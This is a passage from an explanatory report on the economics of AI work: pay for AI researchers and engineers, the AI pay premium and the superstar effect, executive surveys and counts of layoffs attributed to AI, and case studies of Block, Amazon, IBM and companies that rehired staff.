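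The accounting cost is much lower than the market value because companies generally value share awards at the price when they grant them, then spread the cost over the vesting period. The true cost per person was probably somewhat higher than $1.28 million, because the calculation uses the number of employees at the end of September. Anthropic's staff had grown fivefold since the end of 2024, so the average number during the quarter was lower.

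### From postdoctoral researcher to star researcher

The pay figures for different jobs come from several kinds of source. Ravio's *The AI compensation and talent trends shaping the job market in 2026* uses pay data from more than 1,800 technology companies, mostly for the European market. Levels.fyi is a website where technology workers report their own pay. Other publications often quote its figures, including the trade site AI Tech Connect, the recruiting software company Pin, and *As AI threatens to replace tech jobs* (Fore, 2026), which quotes them on start-up salaries. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates for both ends of the pay scale, based on survey data for postdoctoral researchers and news reports for star researchers.

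| Job | Yearly pay | Source and date | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral AI researcher | about $50,000 | Epoch AI, May 2026, from US National Science Foundation data | Rough estimate of annual pay |
| New computer science graduate, US | $81,500 | Fore, March 2026, from the National Association of Colleges and Employers | Expected average starting salary |
| Mid-level software engineer, UK | about £74,000 | Calculated from Ravio, 2026 | Median salary |
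| Mid-level AI or machine learning engineer, UK | £77,700 | Ravio, 2026 | Median salary |
| Software engineer at a venture-backed start-up | $200,000 | Fore, March 2026, from Levels.fyi | Median salary offered, without bonus or shares |
| AI or machine learning engineer, US | $260,000–269,000 | AI Tech Connect, early 2026, from Levels.fyi | Median total compensation |
| Engineer at a frontier lab | about $635,000 (OpenAI), $665,000 (xAI) | Levels.fyi, mid-2026 | Median total compensation |
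| OpenAI software engineer at level 5 | $1.15 million | Pin, 2026, from Levels.fyi | $336,000 salary, $774,000 in shares, and other pay |
| Average Anthropic employee, any job | about $1.28 million | Calculated from Kabir, third quarter of 2026 | Cost to the company, including benefits, payroll taxes and shares |
| Star researcher | over $30 million | Epoch AI, May 2026, from news reports | Rough estimate of total compensation |

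A star researcher earns about 600 times as much as a postdoctoral researcher and nearly 50 times as much as the median OpenAI engineer. Smaller differences in the table are less informative. For example, the $200,000 for start-up engineers is only salary, while the $260,000 for AI engineers includes shares, so the table doesn't show how much of that gap is due to AI skills.

People who report their pay on a website are also not a random sample, and those with large offers may be more eager to compare them. Their valuations of private shares are hard to check. Glassdoor, another site that collects pay reports, put the average US AI or machine learning engineer's pay at $173,482 in February 2026, according to Pin. The Levels.fyi median is about 50% higher, probably because its users more often work at large technology companies.

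AI Tech Connect also gives an average of about $245,000 for the same US engineers, which is lower than its median. In pay data, a few very high earners usually pull the average above the median, so the two numbers may describe different groups of people, even though the site presents them as one market.

Estimates of pay at OpenAI depend heavily on the measure used. Fore's article on start-up pay, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees. This is more than twice the median total compensation in the table, although it covers shares alone. One reason is that a few very large awards raise the average. Samples at individual companies can also be tiny. A Levels.fyi comparison involving recruiters at OpenAI had a sample of seven.

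Job titles also make pay hard to compare. Pin found that engineers with titles such as "backend engineer" filled 71% of the AI and machine learning roles in a survey of its own users. Pave's *AI & ML Talent Insights* (2025), from another company that sells pay data, reports that many employers use "AI engineer" and "machine learning engineer" interchangeably. A product engineer who moves to an AI team without a new title still counts as a product engineer in most pay data, which can make the AI pay premium look smaller than it is.

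### The AI pay premium at the same level

The AI pay premium is how much more an AI specialist earns than a comparable engineer at the same level. In Levels.fyi's analysis of mid-2026, which compared people at the same level, machine learning engineers earned about 1.29 times as much as their peers, down from 1.34 times in late 2024. If a product engineer earns $250,000, a machine learning engineer at the same level would earn about $322,500 at the mid-2026 ratio and $335,000 at the late-2024 ratio. Machine learning engineers' pay may still have risen over that period if their peers' pay rose by a larger percentage.

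At the same time, pay for the top tenth rose from 2.06 to 2.23 times the median. The shrinking average premium and the growing gap at the top could have the same cause. As more engineers learn to adapt and run AI models, employers have less reason to pay extra for ordinary competence, but the few people they consider outstanding remain scarce.

AI Tech Connect reports the opposite trend for staff engineers, a grade above senior. Citing Levels.fyi, it says their AI premium rose from 15.8% in 2024 to 18.7% in the third quarter of 2025. Both trends may be real, because the premium can grow for experienced engineers while shrinking for everyone else. The figures also cover different periods and may be based on different definitions of AI work.

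Ravio's premiums are smaller. Entry-level AI engineers earned 16.0% more than software engineers at the same level. The premium was 7.6% and 5.0% at the next two levels, and 16.2% for the most expert engineers who don't manage anyone. Most managers had no premium, and senior directors of AI engineering earned 4.8% less than their counterparts in software engineering. Ravio suggests that companies now pay more for exceptional builders than for the people who manage them.

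Shares probably explain part of the gap between the American and European figures. Levels.fyi counts total compensation, whereas the clearest of Ravio's figures are salaries. Of the European companies that pay more for AI skills, 42% add a premium to the base salary and only 3% mainly give a larger share allocation. American start-ups, in contrast, have raised AI engineers' shares much faster than their salaries. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*, from a company that manages start-ups' share records, covers January 2024 to February 2026:

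| | Median salary | Median first share grant |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning engineers | +9.1% | +31% |
| All employees who are not managers | +6.4% | nearly +11% |

On these figures, AI engineers' salaries rose about 2.5% relative to those of other non-managers, while their first share grants rose about 18%. The smallest start-ups increased grants most. At start-ups worth between $1 million and $10 million, the median grant to an AI engineer rose by 64%. These companies have little cash, and their shares may turn out to be worthless.

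The premium also depends on where people work. Comparing engineers at the same level doesn't control for employer, and an AI company may pay all its engineers well. In a hypothetical market, a lab pays every engineer at one level $400,000 and a bank pays every engineer at that level $200,000, so neither pays extra for AI skills. Half of the machine learning engineers and a tenth of the product engineers work at the lab, and the rest work at the bank. Machine learning engineers then earn $300,000 on average and product engineers $220,000, an apparent premium of 36%.

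Ravio's data suggest that pay also depends on the employer. Companies whose products depend on AI pay 9.7% more than other companies for the same role, level and country. Their marketing staff earn 11.0% more and their personnel staff 10.0% more, although few of these people build AI models. The premium rises to 17.4% at late-stage AI companies, which have usually raised more money. Some of the apparent premium for AI skills is therefore probably a premium for working at a rich, fast-growing company.

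Premiums based on job adverts are generally larger. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, put the premium for AI skills at 56%. Adverts rarely state the exact level of a job, so part of the premium they show can be due to seniority rather than AI skills. Suppose junior engineers earn $100,000, senior engineers earn $200,000, and AI skills add 10% to either salary. If half of the AI adverts are for senior jobs but only a quarter of the others are, the AI jobs pay $165,000 on average and the others $125,000, so the premium appears to be 32% instead of 10%.

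Location has a similar effect. In Pave's 2025 data, half of all AI and machine learning researchers were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where employers pay more for most jobs. Job adverts state what an employer is prepared to pay, usually only in salary, rather than what the successful applicant gets. US work-visa filings give the wage for an actual position, but they also leave out shares, so they are least informative about jobs where shares make up the largest part of pay.

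The pay premium for AI engineers over other engineers at the same level is the better guide to what a product engineer could gain by moving into AI work, though it probably still overstates the gain for anyone who stays with the same employer. In Ravio's survey, 57% of companies paid no premium for any role or skill, and 27% paid one for AI and machine learning engineers.

### Product engineers' pay since 2022

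The median salary that venture-backed start-ups offered software engineers was $200,000 in early 2026, up 25% from 2022, according to Levels.fyi figures in Fore's article on start-up pay. US consumer prices rose by roughly an eighth over the same period, so the real increase was about 11%. This is only a rough guide to product engineers' pay, because no source here follows the same product engineers over time and adjusts their pay for inflation.

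That is probably more than a typical product engineer gained. The figure includes AI engineers at start-ups, who were in the greatest demand. It also covers only people who received an offer, and start-ups have become choosier. Companies on Carta hired 26,030 people in January 2026, 65% fewer than in January 2022. If they mainly turned away the least experienced applicants, the median offer would have risen even if no engineer could get a higher offer than before.

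Carta's figures for existing start-up employees are less dramatic. The median salary of non-managers across all jobs rose by 6.4% in about two years, while prices rose by almost as much. Carta attributes the increase partly to smaller teams, which leave more money for each remaining employee. The average start-up at Series B, typically the second large funding round, had 53 employees in 2023 and 45 in 2025.

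Employers expected to pay computer science graduates of 2026 an average of $81,500, 7% more than the year before. Fore also quotes a recruiter who has seen start-ups offer some new graduates more than $300,000, nearly four times that average, but such offers go to a small elite.

Graduates' pay has risen, whereas a simple oversupply of graduates should lower starting pay, as in the cobweb model. One possible reason is that the average counts only graduates who found jobs. The payroll data on base pay suggest that firms have hired fewer beginners instead of paying them less. Students who look only at salaries would therefore underestimate the risk of not finding a job.

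The available evidence suggests that product engineers' real pay has been flat or modestly higher since 2022. It does not show that the AI boom raised their pay, because higher interest rates, smaller teams and a shift towards experienced staff also affected the figures.

### The superstar effect

Some star researchers may be vastly better than their colleagues, but a small difference in ability can also produce a large difference in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that this can happen when one person's work reaches a big market and several less able people can't replace a better one. Music meets both conditions. A listener who prefers Taylor Swift, for example, won't be satisfied with two songs by someone else. Epoch AI estimates that Swift earned $60 million to $70 million from Spotify in 2025, while other extremely popular singers earned between $5 million and $25 million.

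A plumber can mend only one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber can't serve the whole country. Epoch AI compared the pay of the top tenth with the median in several US occupations and found a ratio of 4.2 for actors and 1.4 for truck drivers. Levels.fyi's ratio for machine learning engineers, 2.23, falls between the two, although the data come from different sources.

AI research meets the first condition because a handful of models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users. The second condition depends on computing power. Training experiments are expensive, and a lab can run only a limited number of large ones at a time, so hiring more researchers doesn't lead to many more experiments.

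Epoch AI illustrates this with a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A star gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers would only produce the same two insights, so the lab needs the star to get the third. If that insight is worth $100 million, the lab should be willing to pay the star up to $100 million more than a very good researcher, even though the star is only one and a half times as productive. How much of that the star receives depends on how much other labs bid.

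The example relies heavily on the very good researchers all having the same insights. Suppose instead that each has an independent one-in-five chance of getting an insight from each experiment. Two of them would then average 3.6 insights, because 10 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.6, compared with the star's three. If very good researchers earn $2 million each, the lab could beat the star's total for $4 million. Real researchers are probably somewhere in between, because they read the same papers and have similar training but don't all think alike. A large team also takes time to coordinate.

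Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each additional researcher of the same quality adds less than the one before, because fewer ideas remain to be found. If each star in the ten-experiment lab has an independent 30% chance of finding the insight in each experiment, the first star finds 3 insights on average, the second adds 2.1 and the third about 1.5. The superstar effect is therefore strongest for a lab that has no stars yet, such as a late entrant trying to catch up.

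The superstar effect is difficult to test because nobody has a good measure of researchers' quality. Benchmarks such as METR's RE-Bench use small, isolated tasks, while research at a lab involves huge codebases, vague goals and many colleagues. Pay alone is poor evidence of ability, because a researcher who earns 100 times as much as another may be only slightly better if the effect explains much of the pay gap.

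### Races, secrets and overpayment

Several other forces, possibly acting together, could raise pay at the top. Frontier labs believe they are in a race, and the prize could be worth trillions of dollars a year. If the winner would gain $10 trillion, raising a lab's chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $100 million. A race can therefore justify very large offers even if a researcher's contribution is tiny. It can also push pay above the researcher's value to society, since some of the gain comes at the expense of rival labs. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend heavily to trade slightly sooner than their competitors.

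Researchers also know trade secrets. They know which of their lab's expensive experiments succeeded and, perhaps more usefully, which failed, so a rival that hires them can avoid repeating the failures. If a failed training run costs $50 million, knowing about two of them in advance may be worth $100 million. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, unlike good judgement, so it would explain large payments on joining better than years of high pay.

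Some star researchers earn more because they manage others, so their pay reflects a whole team's work. The effects of different skills may also multiply. Someone 1.5 times as good as a colleague at choosing experiments, at writing the code and at coordinating thousands of chips could be about 3.4 times as productive overall.

Labs may also overestimate how much researchers' quality matters, a possibility that Epoch AI raises in a footnote. Competitive bidding makes this mistake more expensive. Suppose a researcher is worth $20 million a year to any lab, and three labs estimate the value at $10 million, $20 million and $40 million. The most optimistic lab wins and pays just over $20 million if it only has to beat the next bidder. If two labs estimate $40 million, the price rises to that amount. Economists call the winner's tendency to overpay in such bidding the "winner's curse".

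The companies can afford such mistakes for now. Anthropic spent more than twice its revenue on staff in 2023, but only 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has also committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure. A researcher who helps a lab use $10 billion of computing power 1% more efficiently saves it $100 million, so high pay may be worthwhile even when the researcher's contribution is uncertain.

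### The reported offers of 2025

The best-known offers came from Meta, which tried to recruit researchers from OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered signing bonuses as high as $100 million. Altman was describing a competitor's offers, and his statement doesn't establish what anyone accepted. Epoch AI calls the $100 million packages "alleged".

A "$100 million bonus" could mean a payment on signing or a package of shares worth that much over four years, which comes to $25 million a year and depends on the recipient staying. The share package would be close to Epoch AI's estimate of more than $30 million a year for a star, but that agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI based its estimate on news reports.

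A researcher can also end up with far less than the total value of an offer. Kabir reports that a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026, after one year. If such a package vested evenly over four years, someone who left after the first would keep a quarter of it, or possibly less, because packages can also include performance targets.

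High pay hasn't made AI specialists stay longer on average. In Pave's data from February 2025, 28% of AI and machine learning engineers without management duties left their jobs each year, compared with 17% of software engineers. One would expect frequent moves when rivals keep making better offers, and these moves give companies a reason to tie pay to shares that vest slowly. But Pin cites a 2025 finding by the investment firm SignalFire that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for two years while paying considerably less than OpenAI. Recruiters interviewed for Ravio's report said that when every offer is large, candidates choose based on the problems they will work on, their colleagues and their access to computing power.

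Epoch AI expects the superstar effect to grow as more people use AI and as researchers spend more time directing teams of coding agents, because good judgement about what to try would then guide far more work. That forecast depends on agents remaining worse than the best people at choosing experiments. If agents acquire that judgement, a lab could run many copies of them, and the scarcity behind star researchers' pay would disappear.

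## What employers say and the layoffs they attribute to AI

Meta was bidding for star researchers in 2025, and by March 2026 it was reportedly planning to cut a fifth of its staff. Some employers who link layoffs to AI say that it already does the work, some say that it soon will, and others say that they need the money to pay for AI.

Surveys of executives are the most direct evidence that expectations about AI have led to job cuts. In one survey, 60% of executives said they had cut staff because of what they expected AI to do, while only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they were using. Other surveys found much smaller effects. Companies have blamed AI for many more layoffs in 2026 than in 2025, but they choose which reasons to publicise, so the count is a poor measure of the tools' effect on jobs.

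### Job cuts in anticipation of AI

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, quotes these results:

| What the executives' firms had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
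| Large staff cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large staff cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

About ten times as many executives had made large staff cuts because of what they expected from AI as had made them because of AI they had installed. The 2% in the second group doesn't include executives who made smaller cuts, so the share who had reduced staff because of AI they were using could be higher.

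The 29% who were hiring less are like a manager who leaves a junior post empty because AI may soon automate it. Layoff counts don't include these decisions because nobody loses a job.

The answers may not be reliable because executives are explaining their own decisions. A firm that hired too many engineers in 2021 and later dismissed some could easily describe the cuts as preparation for AI. The percentages are also shares of firms, not jobs, so a firm that laid off five people counts as much as one that laid off 5,000.

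A February 2026 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research found almost the opposite. Averbook's *What the March 2026 AI Jobs Data Actually Tells Us* reports that 90% of the executives in the study said AI had had no effect on employment at their own firms. Wording may explain some of the difference, since an executive who cut jobs before installing any AI could truthfully say AI itself had changed nothing. But wording alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap, and Davenport and Srinivasan's respondents may work at firms that are unusually interested in AI.

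Cutting staff early is also not necessarily a mistake. Coding agents improved greatly in the year after the survey, so an executive who cut staff in 2025 because agents would soon handle day-long tasks was right about the agents, but may have been wrong about how much of an engineer's job consists of such tasks. Davenport and Srinivasan still advise against cutting early, and Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes their view that getting ahead of what AI can deliver today "creates risk, not efficiency".

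### What finance chiefs expect

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 executives, most of them chief financial officers of US firms, to estimate AI's effects. They ran the survey near the end of 2025 with Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The answers, weighted to represent the whole economy, imply that AI will reduce employment by just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs, with a 95% range of 262,000 to 741,000. Firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7% on average, while smaller firms expected a tiny increase.

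Press coverage made the result look more dramatic. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, compared the 502,000 jobs with the roughly 55,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI in 2025. But the 502,000 is a net change in employment, so it includes posts that firms leave empty when someone resigns, which the layoff count excludes. Angelo also reported that 44% of the finance chiefs planned AI-related job cuts. In the paper, 44% named some work that AI would replace, but their firms might move people to other work instead of dismissing them.

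The job estimate is also rough because executives chose a range, such as a fall of 1 to 5%, and Baslandze and colleagues used its midpoint. A firm that expected to lose 1% of its staff therefore counts as losing 3%, and one that expected to lose 0.5% counts as losing none.

The finance chiefs said AI had raised output per worker by about 2% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain from the same executives' answers about revenue and staff, and found an average of about 0.6%, less than a third of the executives' own estimate. For example, if AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.5% and reduces its staff by 0.1%, revenue per worker rises by about 0.6%.

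The productivity gains executives perceived may be real but slow to reach revenue, because staff spend time learning the tools and new products take a while to sell. Baslandze and colleagues favour this explanation, noting that the gains executives saw in 2025 were close to those implied by their revenue and staffing forecasts for 2026. This is weak support, because the same executives made the forecasts and may have been too optimistic, like the developers in METR's first trial who thought AI had saved them time. John Graham, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune that the productivity executives see is more of a wish than a realised fact.

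If the amount of work stayed the same, a manager with 1,000 engineers would need about 20 fewer after a 2% productivity gain and about six fewer after a 0.6% gain.

The survey is mildly encouraging for software engineers. Small firms expected to employ more skilled technical staff, a group that includes engineers, data analysts and scientists, and large firms expected little change. When executives described AI's effects on particular jobs, they mentioned it replacing computing and IT work about 60% as often as they mentioned it improving that work. For office and administrative jobs, they mentioned replacement twice as often as improvement. But computing had the third-highest ratio of replacement to improvement among the eight occupational groups, and the answers don't separate junior engineers from senior ones.

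### Why surveys of executives disagree

Chief executives of large US companies were even more optimistic in a survey by the consultancy KPMG, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a survey in which the bank asked its own investment bankers what their clients were doing. By contrast, nearly every chief executive in a survey by the consultancy Mercer expected some cuts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*.

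| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, January–February 2026 | 100 US chief executives | AI's effect on their workforce in 2026 | 9% planned cuts, 55% expected more hiring, 36% expected no change |
| KPMG, summer 2025 | Chief executives worldwide | Cuts in some areas within two to five years | 35% planned them |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2025 | More than 100 of its bankers | Clients already cutting jobs because of AI | 11% of clients, and 31% in technology, media and communications |
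| Mercer | Chief executives, within a survey of nearly 12,000 people | Any AI-driven staff cuts within two years | 99% expected some |

These answers conflict less than they appear to, because a company that plans to replace 50 support staff with a chatbot and hire 200 engineers would count in both Mercer's 99% and KPMG's 55%. Executives also expect larger cuts when asked about a longer period. Goldman's bankers expected their clients' total headcount to fall by 4% within a year and by 11% within three years. In technology, they expected a 10% fall within three years.

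KPMG's result is evidence against widespread cuts in early 2026. But Tim Walsh, who runs KPMG in the US, told Axios that most companies could not yet see a return on the AI they were using. Chief executives who planned to hire more people because of AI were therefore also acting largely on expectations, so hype can lead companies to add jobs as well as cut them.

In Goldman's survey, technology, media and communications companies were almost three times as likely as the average client to be cutting jobs because of AI, so an economy-wide average probably understates what has happened to software engineers. However, the bankers were answering for their clients and may have relied heavily on what those clients said in public.

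*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce. Companies with high returns from the technology had made cuts about as often as those with small or negative returns.

Companies with the best results from AI did not cut jobs more often than others. They should have if companies were cutting mainly because AI had taken over the work, so expectations or ordinary cost pressure seem to have led to many of the cuts. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and savings from recent layoffs may take a year or more to show up. Companies with poor returns may also have cut jobs to offset their spending on AI. Baslandze and colleagues' data show a similar pattern to Gartner's. Firms that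 invested in AI to develop products or reach customers had larger productivity gains, but firms that invested to reduce labour costs did not reliably make such gains.

### Counting the layoffs

The usual source for figures on AI layoffs in the US is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts. In November 2026, employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts, the most since May, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, two-thirds of them in 2026.

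| Announced US job cuts, January–November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI named as a reason | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All others | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because the other cuts halved. Some of that fall could come from companies giving a new reason for the same layoffs, but most of it can't, because relabelling layoffs doesn't change an industry's total. Government, retail and warehousing employers together announced roughly 400,000 fewer cuts for all reasons, according to the industry figures Blumenfeld (2026) gives in *Challenger Report*.

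Relabelling ordinary cuts as AI cuts is more plausible in technology. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts for all reasons, about 25,000 more than in the same months of 2025, while cuts blamed on AI across all industries rose by about 88,000. Until November, mostly technology companies blamed AI. If they account for most of the 88,000, they must have announced far fewer cuts for other reasons than the year before. That could be because they relabelled ordinary cuts, or because AI became a real cause just as the correction after the pandemic hiring boom was ending.

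The monthly figures vary too much to reflect changes in the tools' abilities. Employers blamed AI for 8,688 cuts in August, September and October combined, and for more than twice as many in November. Most of the November increase probably came from Procter & Gamble, the Ohio-based household goods maker, which gave AI as one reason for a plan to cut 20 to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. The plan spans four years and affects few software engineers, but all its cuts are counted in the month it was announced.

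Some announced cuts never happen, and Challenger counts the reasons employers give without checking them. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Challenger's count also leaves out reduced hiring, which was the main way large firms that bought Copilot adjusted, with no detectable rise in departures. No figure shows how many of the cuts fell on engineers, since technology companies also employ recruiters, sales staff and managers.

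### Reasons to blame AI, and reasons not to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI was also displacing some workers. Blaming AI lets a company look modern when admitting that it cut staff to protect its profit margins would make it look weak. The Financial Times writer Robert Armstrong, quoted by Work Forward, adds that blaming AI is politically safer than blaming President Trump's tariffs.

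Companies that sell AI have a further motive to attribute their layoffs to it, because doing so advertises their products. If a cloud company tells customers that AI saves labour, they will expect the company itself to need fewer people. According to Work Forward, some chief executives also mention AI to frighten the remaining staff into using it.

Investors don't reliably reward companies for announcing AI layoffs. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to an AI layoff was close to zero, and the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. Some companies did gain. Shares in Block, a payments company, rose more than 20% in early trading after it announced deep cuts in February 2026. Executives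 are likely to remember a jump that large better than dozens of cases with little reaction, so the average may not deter them from announcing AI layoffs.

A company may also prefer not to mention AI when it cuts jobs. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of staff reviews on Glassdoor and found that employees' attitudes to AI worsened sharply after their company announced AI layoffs. More hostile attitudes were associated with lower productivity. It is uncertain whether the hostility lowers productivity, because badly run companies may have both unhappy employees and weak results. Still, a manager who wants engineers to adopt coding agents has a reason not to present the agents as their replacements. A company can also leave a job unfilled without explaining why in public.

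The layoff count therefore probably overstates AI's role in dismissals at companies that want to impress investors, and understates the number of jobs lost to AI through reduced hiring. The size of each error is unknown, so adding or subtracting a fixed share wouldn't correct the total.

### Block says AI does the work

Block, which owns Square and Cash App, made the strongest claim that AI was already doing the work. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. In a letter to shareholders, he argued that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better" (Fortune, 2026).

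Dorsey has also given a reason for the cuts that has less to do with AI's abilities. According to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish article from December, he said that the chain of command had slowed the flow of information and that Block wanted fewer bosses. Overhiring may also explain the cuts. Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019, and even after the cuts it was more than 50% larger than that.

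Block has not reversed its layoffs. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported that about four people had returned within weeks, including some in engineering, and that one blamed the layoff on a "clerical error". That is about one in every thousand people dismissed. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

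Block's finances don't show whether AI took over the work of the 4,000 people it cut or whether the company hadn't needed all of that work. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit rose 22% to $3.23 billion and adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), which credits the gain almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. These figures imply increases of about $580 million and $440 million, so the costs between the two rose by about $140 million despite the smaller payroll, partly because loan losses increased. The results do show that Block could grow for several quarters without those 4,000 people.

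### Amazon prepares for AI, and others pay for it

Amazon's cuts partly fit the expectation that AI will soon do the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, it said it needed to be leaner to prepare for advanced AI. Layoff notices in four states indicated that almost 40% of the jobs lost there were in engineering. Days later, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AI was not the reason, at least for now, and blamed layers of management that had built up as the company grew. Anyone who sorts layoffs by official reason could therefore classify Amazon differently depending on which statement they used. Amazon cut another 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026.

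Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to cut staff to free up cash for heavy spending on data centres, according to Angelo's report on the Gartner survey. Atlassian, which makes project management software, gave a similar reason when it cut a tenth of its workforce in March 2026, saying it would invest the savings in AI and sales. This reason doesn't depend on AI tools being able to do the work of the people laid off, so these companies might have cut the same jobs even if coding agents had stopped improving.

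Layoffs can pay for only a small part of such spending. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres in a year, dismissing 10,000 employees who cost $400,000 each saves $4 billion a year, or 4% of that spending. The effect on reported profit is larger. If the company spreads the cost of the data centres over five years, it reduces annual profit by $20 billion, and the layoffs offset a fifth of that. A company that worries about its quarterly earnings therefore has more reason to cut staff than one that only needs the cash.

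Some companies may also lay off employees before AI does their work. Ma and colleagues found companies that dismissed employees first to free up money to invest in AI. They also found that announcements of AI investment and AI layoffs became more frequent together, although both would have risen anyway as more companies adopted AI.

Companies can also reorganise because of their AI spending. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, said in October that AI agents could start to appear on companies' organisation charts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, links such changes to the need to justify that spending, so the reason Block's chief executive gave may not fully explain even that company's case.

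### Rehiring

Companies that overestimate AI may have to bring people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had relied on a chatbot for customer service, began recruiting human agents again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Bussewitz (2026) describes both cases in the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* and notes that nobody knows how common such reversals are. Neither company was replacing software engineers, so the cases are weak evidence about coding agents.

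Surveys of rehiring are hard to interpret. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reports that 52% of workers in the US and UK had encountered people returning to jobs they had lost to AI. But if a company with 10,000 employees rehires five people, thousands of their colleagues could truthfully say they had encountered this. The share of dismissed people who return would be much more useful, and at Block it was tiny.

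Some reversals of these layoffs probably go unreported. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that firms whose shareholders liked the original cuts tend to reverse them quietly. An engineering manager can also refill a post under another title or with a contractor. Bussewitz's interviewees say companies often misjudge work that is missing from job descriptions, such as knowing how a poorly documented process runs. Software teams plausibly face the same risk.

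### IBM hires more beginners

IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US that year, including for software developers. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said IBM had rewritten its junior jobs so that new developers would spend less time on routine coding and more time with customers. LaMoreaux also argued that if companies stop recruiting beginners, they will run short of mid-level staff a few years later and have to hire them from competitors at high cost.

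IBM expects AI to take over much of the routine coding, as do companies that cut junior posts, but it has made the opposite decision because it sees beginners as people who can learn a different job. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, predicted at the Davos meeting in January that AI would displace about 10% of jobs in the wider economy but create more than it displaced.

IBM has only announced a plan, and if the starting number is small, tripling it may still leave it small. IBM also sells AI systems and advice on using them, so it benefits if customers believe that AI changes junior jobs without eliminating them.

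## Whether hype is crowding out engineering expertise

Banks, hospitals and airlines depend on software that only experienced engineers can keep running, and these engineers take years to train. Critics of the AI boom argue that it is crowding out this expertise by drawing away money and talent. They say that companies cut engineering teams to pay for data centres, and that frontier labs outbid universities and ordinary employers for people who would have taught or led other engineers. They also say that researchers give up work on testing and reliability because grants and citations favour AI, and that firms stop hiring beginners, which leads students to choose other subjects.

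Each of these decisions may make sense for the company or person making it, but others would share the harm from any shortage that follows. The shortage would also appear late, because a firm that stops training juniors today won't miss them until it needs seniors in five or ten years. If agents are less capable by then than managers expected, nobody will be able to make up the missing years of training quickly.

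The argument that AI hype is crowding out engineering expertise combines four claims, about money, talent, research attention and the supply of future engineers. Researchers have measured a shift of research attention towards AI, a fall in computer science enrolment, and some movement of talent, though less than the headlines about pay suggest. There is no good evidence on whether AI spending reduces engineering budgets, or whether any of these changes has already left companies short of engineering skill.

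### AI spending and engineering budgets

In a Nature commentary, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and were on course to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and other infrastructure. These totals probably include some investment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

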